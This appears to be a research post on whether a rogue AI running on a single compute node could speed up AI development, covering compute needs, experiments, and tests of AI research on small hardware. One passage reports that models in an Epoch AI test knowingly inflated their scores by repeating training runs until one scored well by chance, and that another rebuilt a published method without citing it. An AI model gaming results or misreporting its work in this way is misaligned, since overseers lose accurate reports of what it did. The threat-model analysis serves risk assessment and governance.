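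Some improvements also work much better at large scale. In experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design in a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 91% of all efficiency gains at the 2025 frontier to two such changes: the transformer, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from building larger clusters, which a rogue AI on one node couldn't do. The evidence is limited, since the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the 91% figure is an extrapolation to runs 100,000 times larger.

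Training spread over many small sites could also weaken the barrier. Barnett points out that researchers at leading companies and elsewhere keep publishing better methods for training across distant machines, and one group has trained a model with 72 billion weights over the internet. If such methods worked at frontier scale, a developer could use many clusters that were each too small to attract attention. Governments might respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers.

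### The need for experiments

The years in the table cover only the final training run. Ostrovsky found that such runs made up less than a quarter of research computing at three AI companies, and most of the rest went to experiments. If a rogue AI needed the same mix, it would need at least four times as much computing in total, which would add about 15 months to the wait at the slowest rate and four months at the fastest.

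Small experiments can also be misleading. Researchers at the University of Chicago reviewed past advances in training and ran some small tests. They report in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest advances needed a lot of computation to develop and validate. A system confined to one node might therefore have a very good idea but be unable to tell it from the many that only work in small models.

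Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* takes a more optimistic view of how far AI research could go on fixed hardware. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments each year. Progress then speeds up if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles efficiency, and fizzles out if it yields less. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold.

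Epoch AI thinks computing limits will probably prevent an extreme acceleration, but gives about a 15% chance that automated research could make training 100,000 times more efficient in one year. That would be more than enough to close the 5,000-fold gap. However, the estimate is for AI research in general, not for research by an AI limited to one node.

A simple model shows how much the difference in hardware might matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of progress is proportional to:

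labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45

OpenAI's research and training used roughly 850,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 100,000 times as many as one node has. With the same amount of labor but a hundred-thousandth of the computing, progress would be about 180 times slower. The AI doing that labor would also have to run on the node. Nobody has tested the formula at such extremes, so 180 is a rough estimate, but even if it is ten times too high, the node would need 18 years to do what OpenAI does in one.

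Tadepalli was responding to evidence that AI is already speeding up research at a leading company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's estimates from an 11-week study of Anthropic. The company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Other analyses of the data gave a speedup of 1.1 to 2.9 times.

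Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Tadepalli argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it will also buy more computing for their experiments, and that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once this is counted. If so, limiting research computing would slow AI development even when AI does most of the work.

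### Tests of AI research on small hardware

Two groups have tested how well AI can do research with about one node's worth of hardware. In both tests, that hardware ran only the experiments, and the AI models ran elsewhere.

Prime Intellect gave 18 models a node of eight H200s for up to about eight days, with no internet access. The models had to train a very small language model, with 124 million weights, to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible. The starting method took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap. K3's best result was 2,930, compared with 3,240 for its predecessor, K2.7.

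The models mostly came up with similar ideas, but the better ones tested them more carefully, repeating borderline experiments and returning to rejected ideas after other parts of the method had changed. None of the models invented a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect doesn't claim that the improvements would carry over to large models, and K3 has more than 20,000 times as many weights as the model in the test. Still, a K3 node and an H200 node for its experiments would together draw less than 25 kilowatts, so this kind of research is well within reach of a small installation.

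An even smaller project found improvements faster. *An apple-picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that tried about 700 changes to the researcher Andrej Karpathy's training code in two days. The agent found about 20 improvements that Karpathy hadn't found himself, and together they made training about 11% faster.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. That method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes, and neither AI had seen it. Each AI could use 3,000 GPU-hours, or about 16 days on one node.

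Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it slowed training, and when Epoch AI compared results after equal training time, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol could see. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their results. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, and their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the score. If a rogue AI fooled itself or its other copies in this way, it would waste scarce computing on methods that don't work.

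Newer models did better, but they had an unfair advantage because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original result, which suggests that the models had trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying them out.

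Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they note that models are improving exceptionally fast. The test covers one problem, and it's hard to know how much extra computing would have helped. The test and Prime Intellect's results together suggest that, on a single node, current models can combine and tune known methods but aren't yet good at inventing new ones.

### Research by inference alone

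Mathematics is the clearest example of valuable research that doesn't need a large cluster for experiments. An AI can find a proof by inference alone, and a proof-checking program can confirm it on an ordinary computer. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI research will soon see similar progress. Barnett's case for acting before anyone trains a dangerous model relies on a similar expectation.

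Some of this mathematics is about algorithms. In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams published a faster method, based on a proof by an Anthropic model, for the classic problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the number of steps had to grow roughly with the square of the list's length. The new method reduces the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a billion numbers, that is less than 2% fewer steps, ignoring the method's overheads. The result matters in theory, but such a discovery doesn't necessarily make computers noticeably faster.

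The comparison with mathematics works best for improvements that an AI can check with little computation. If it rewrites the code that runs its model, it can confirm within minutes that the output is the same and the speed is higher. No proof shows that a new training method will produce a more capable model, so somebody has to train one and see. A rogue AI could use inference to choose better experiments, and a much more capable AI than today's might need very few. But if an idea only works in large models, the AI would still need access to a large cluster, or would have to persuade someone who has one to try the idea.
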